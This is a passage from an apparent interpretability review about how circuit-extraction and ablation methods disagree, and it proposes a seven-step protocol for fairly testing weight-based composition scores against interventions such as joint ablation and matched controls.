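Agreement between circuits also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a transformer trained on simple logic proofs, one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. It was much higher when they compared the top ten heads, but fell sharply when they broke ties between heads at random. A comparison between a weight map and an ablation study could go wrong in the same way, particularly in models where heads share weights and many scores are tied.

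Some redundancy is probably real. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 7B that found several interchangeable pathways writing the answer simultaneously. But changing the method doesn't always produce a different circuit. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used several kinds of counterfactual to look for the parts of protein language models that detect repeated sequences. The circuits differed in size, but the smallest lay largely inside the others, and circuits found with one kind of counterfactual still worked when tested with another.

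### How researchers can make interventions more reliable

Researchers who rely on interventions have answers to most of these problems, and the work on conditional co-ablation uses four of them.

Joint ablation handles redundancy if researchers have some idea of which components to remove together. Gong and colleagues had to supply the name movers themselves. One name mover was enough to rank the backups well, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score from 94% to 74%.

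Matched controls separate a specific effect from general damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that changed the output as much as the name movers did, hurt performance on IOI as much, and lay at a similar depth. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the known backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Good controls are not always available, as Wang found with the very large induction community in Pythia-2.8B.

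Repeating an intervention with different kinds of replacement values shows whether the result depends on unusual activations. The backups' ranking score stayed between 94% and 97% whether the replacements were zeros, averages, values from other prompts or random values of a similar size. Scores from removing single heads varied more, between 60% and 75%.

Held-out prompts protect against choosing components that happened to matter on one sample, but they don't correct a flaw that affects every sample. In the ablation audit, the ranking of heads barely changed on new prompts (a correlation of 0.97), and the known induction heads were still missing from the top five.

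### What a fair comparison needs

These precautions also show how to test a weight score against an intervention without assuming in advance that either is right. A suitable study would:

1. Fix the score, the preparation of the weights and the rule for ties before running any intervention.
2. Choose both high-scoring and ordinary connections, matched by kind of composition and distance between layers.
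3. Change only what the score describes. For a K-composition score, that means the direct path from one writer to one reader's keys, with the MLPs in between held fixed.
4. Use at least two kinds of replacement, and check that the replacement values fall within the range the reader normally receives.
5. Measure the reader's own attention or output on a continuous scale before looking at the model's answer.
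6. Repeat the test after removing the reader's other likely sources of the same information, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones.
7. Report results on prompts that played no part in choosing the connections or the replacement values.

The sixth step determines how to count a high score with no measured effect. If an effect appears once the other sources are also removed, the score was right, and removing one source alone did not reveal the connection. If no effect appears, the score failed to predict what happens on those prompts. When a low score comes with a large effect, the first thing to check is the intervention, especially whether the replacement values were unusual or the influence passed through layer normalization. If the effect remains after these checks, the score failed to detect a channel, perhaps because the channel is too narrow to stand out from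 the rest of the matrix.

Some of the models should also have a known circuit, so that researchers can judge both methods against it instead of using either method as the standard. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes one such model, trained to perform IOI in a specified way, and researchers could compute composition scores for it.
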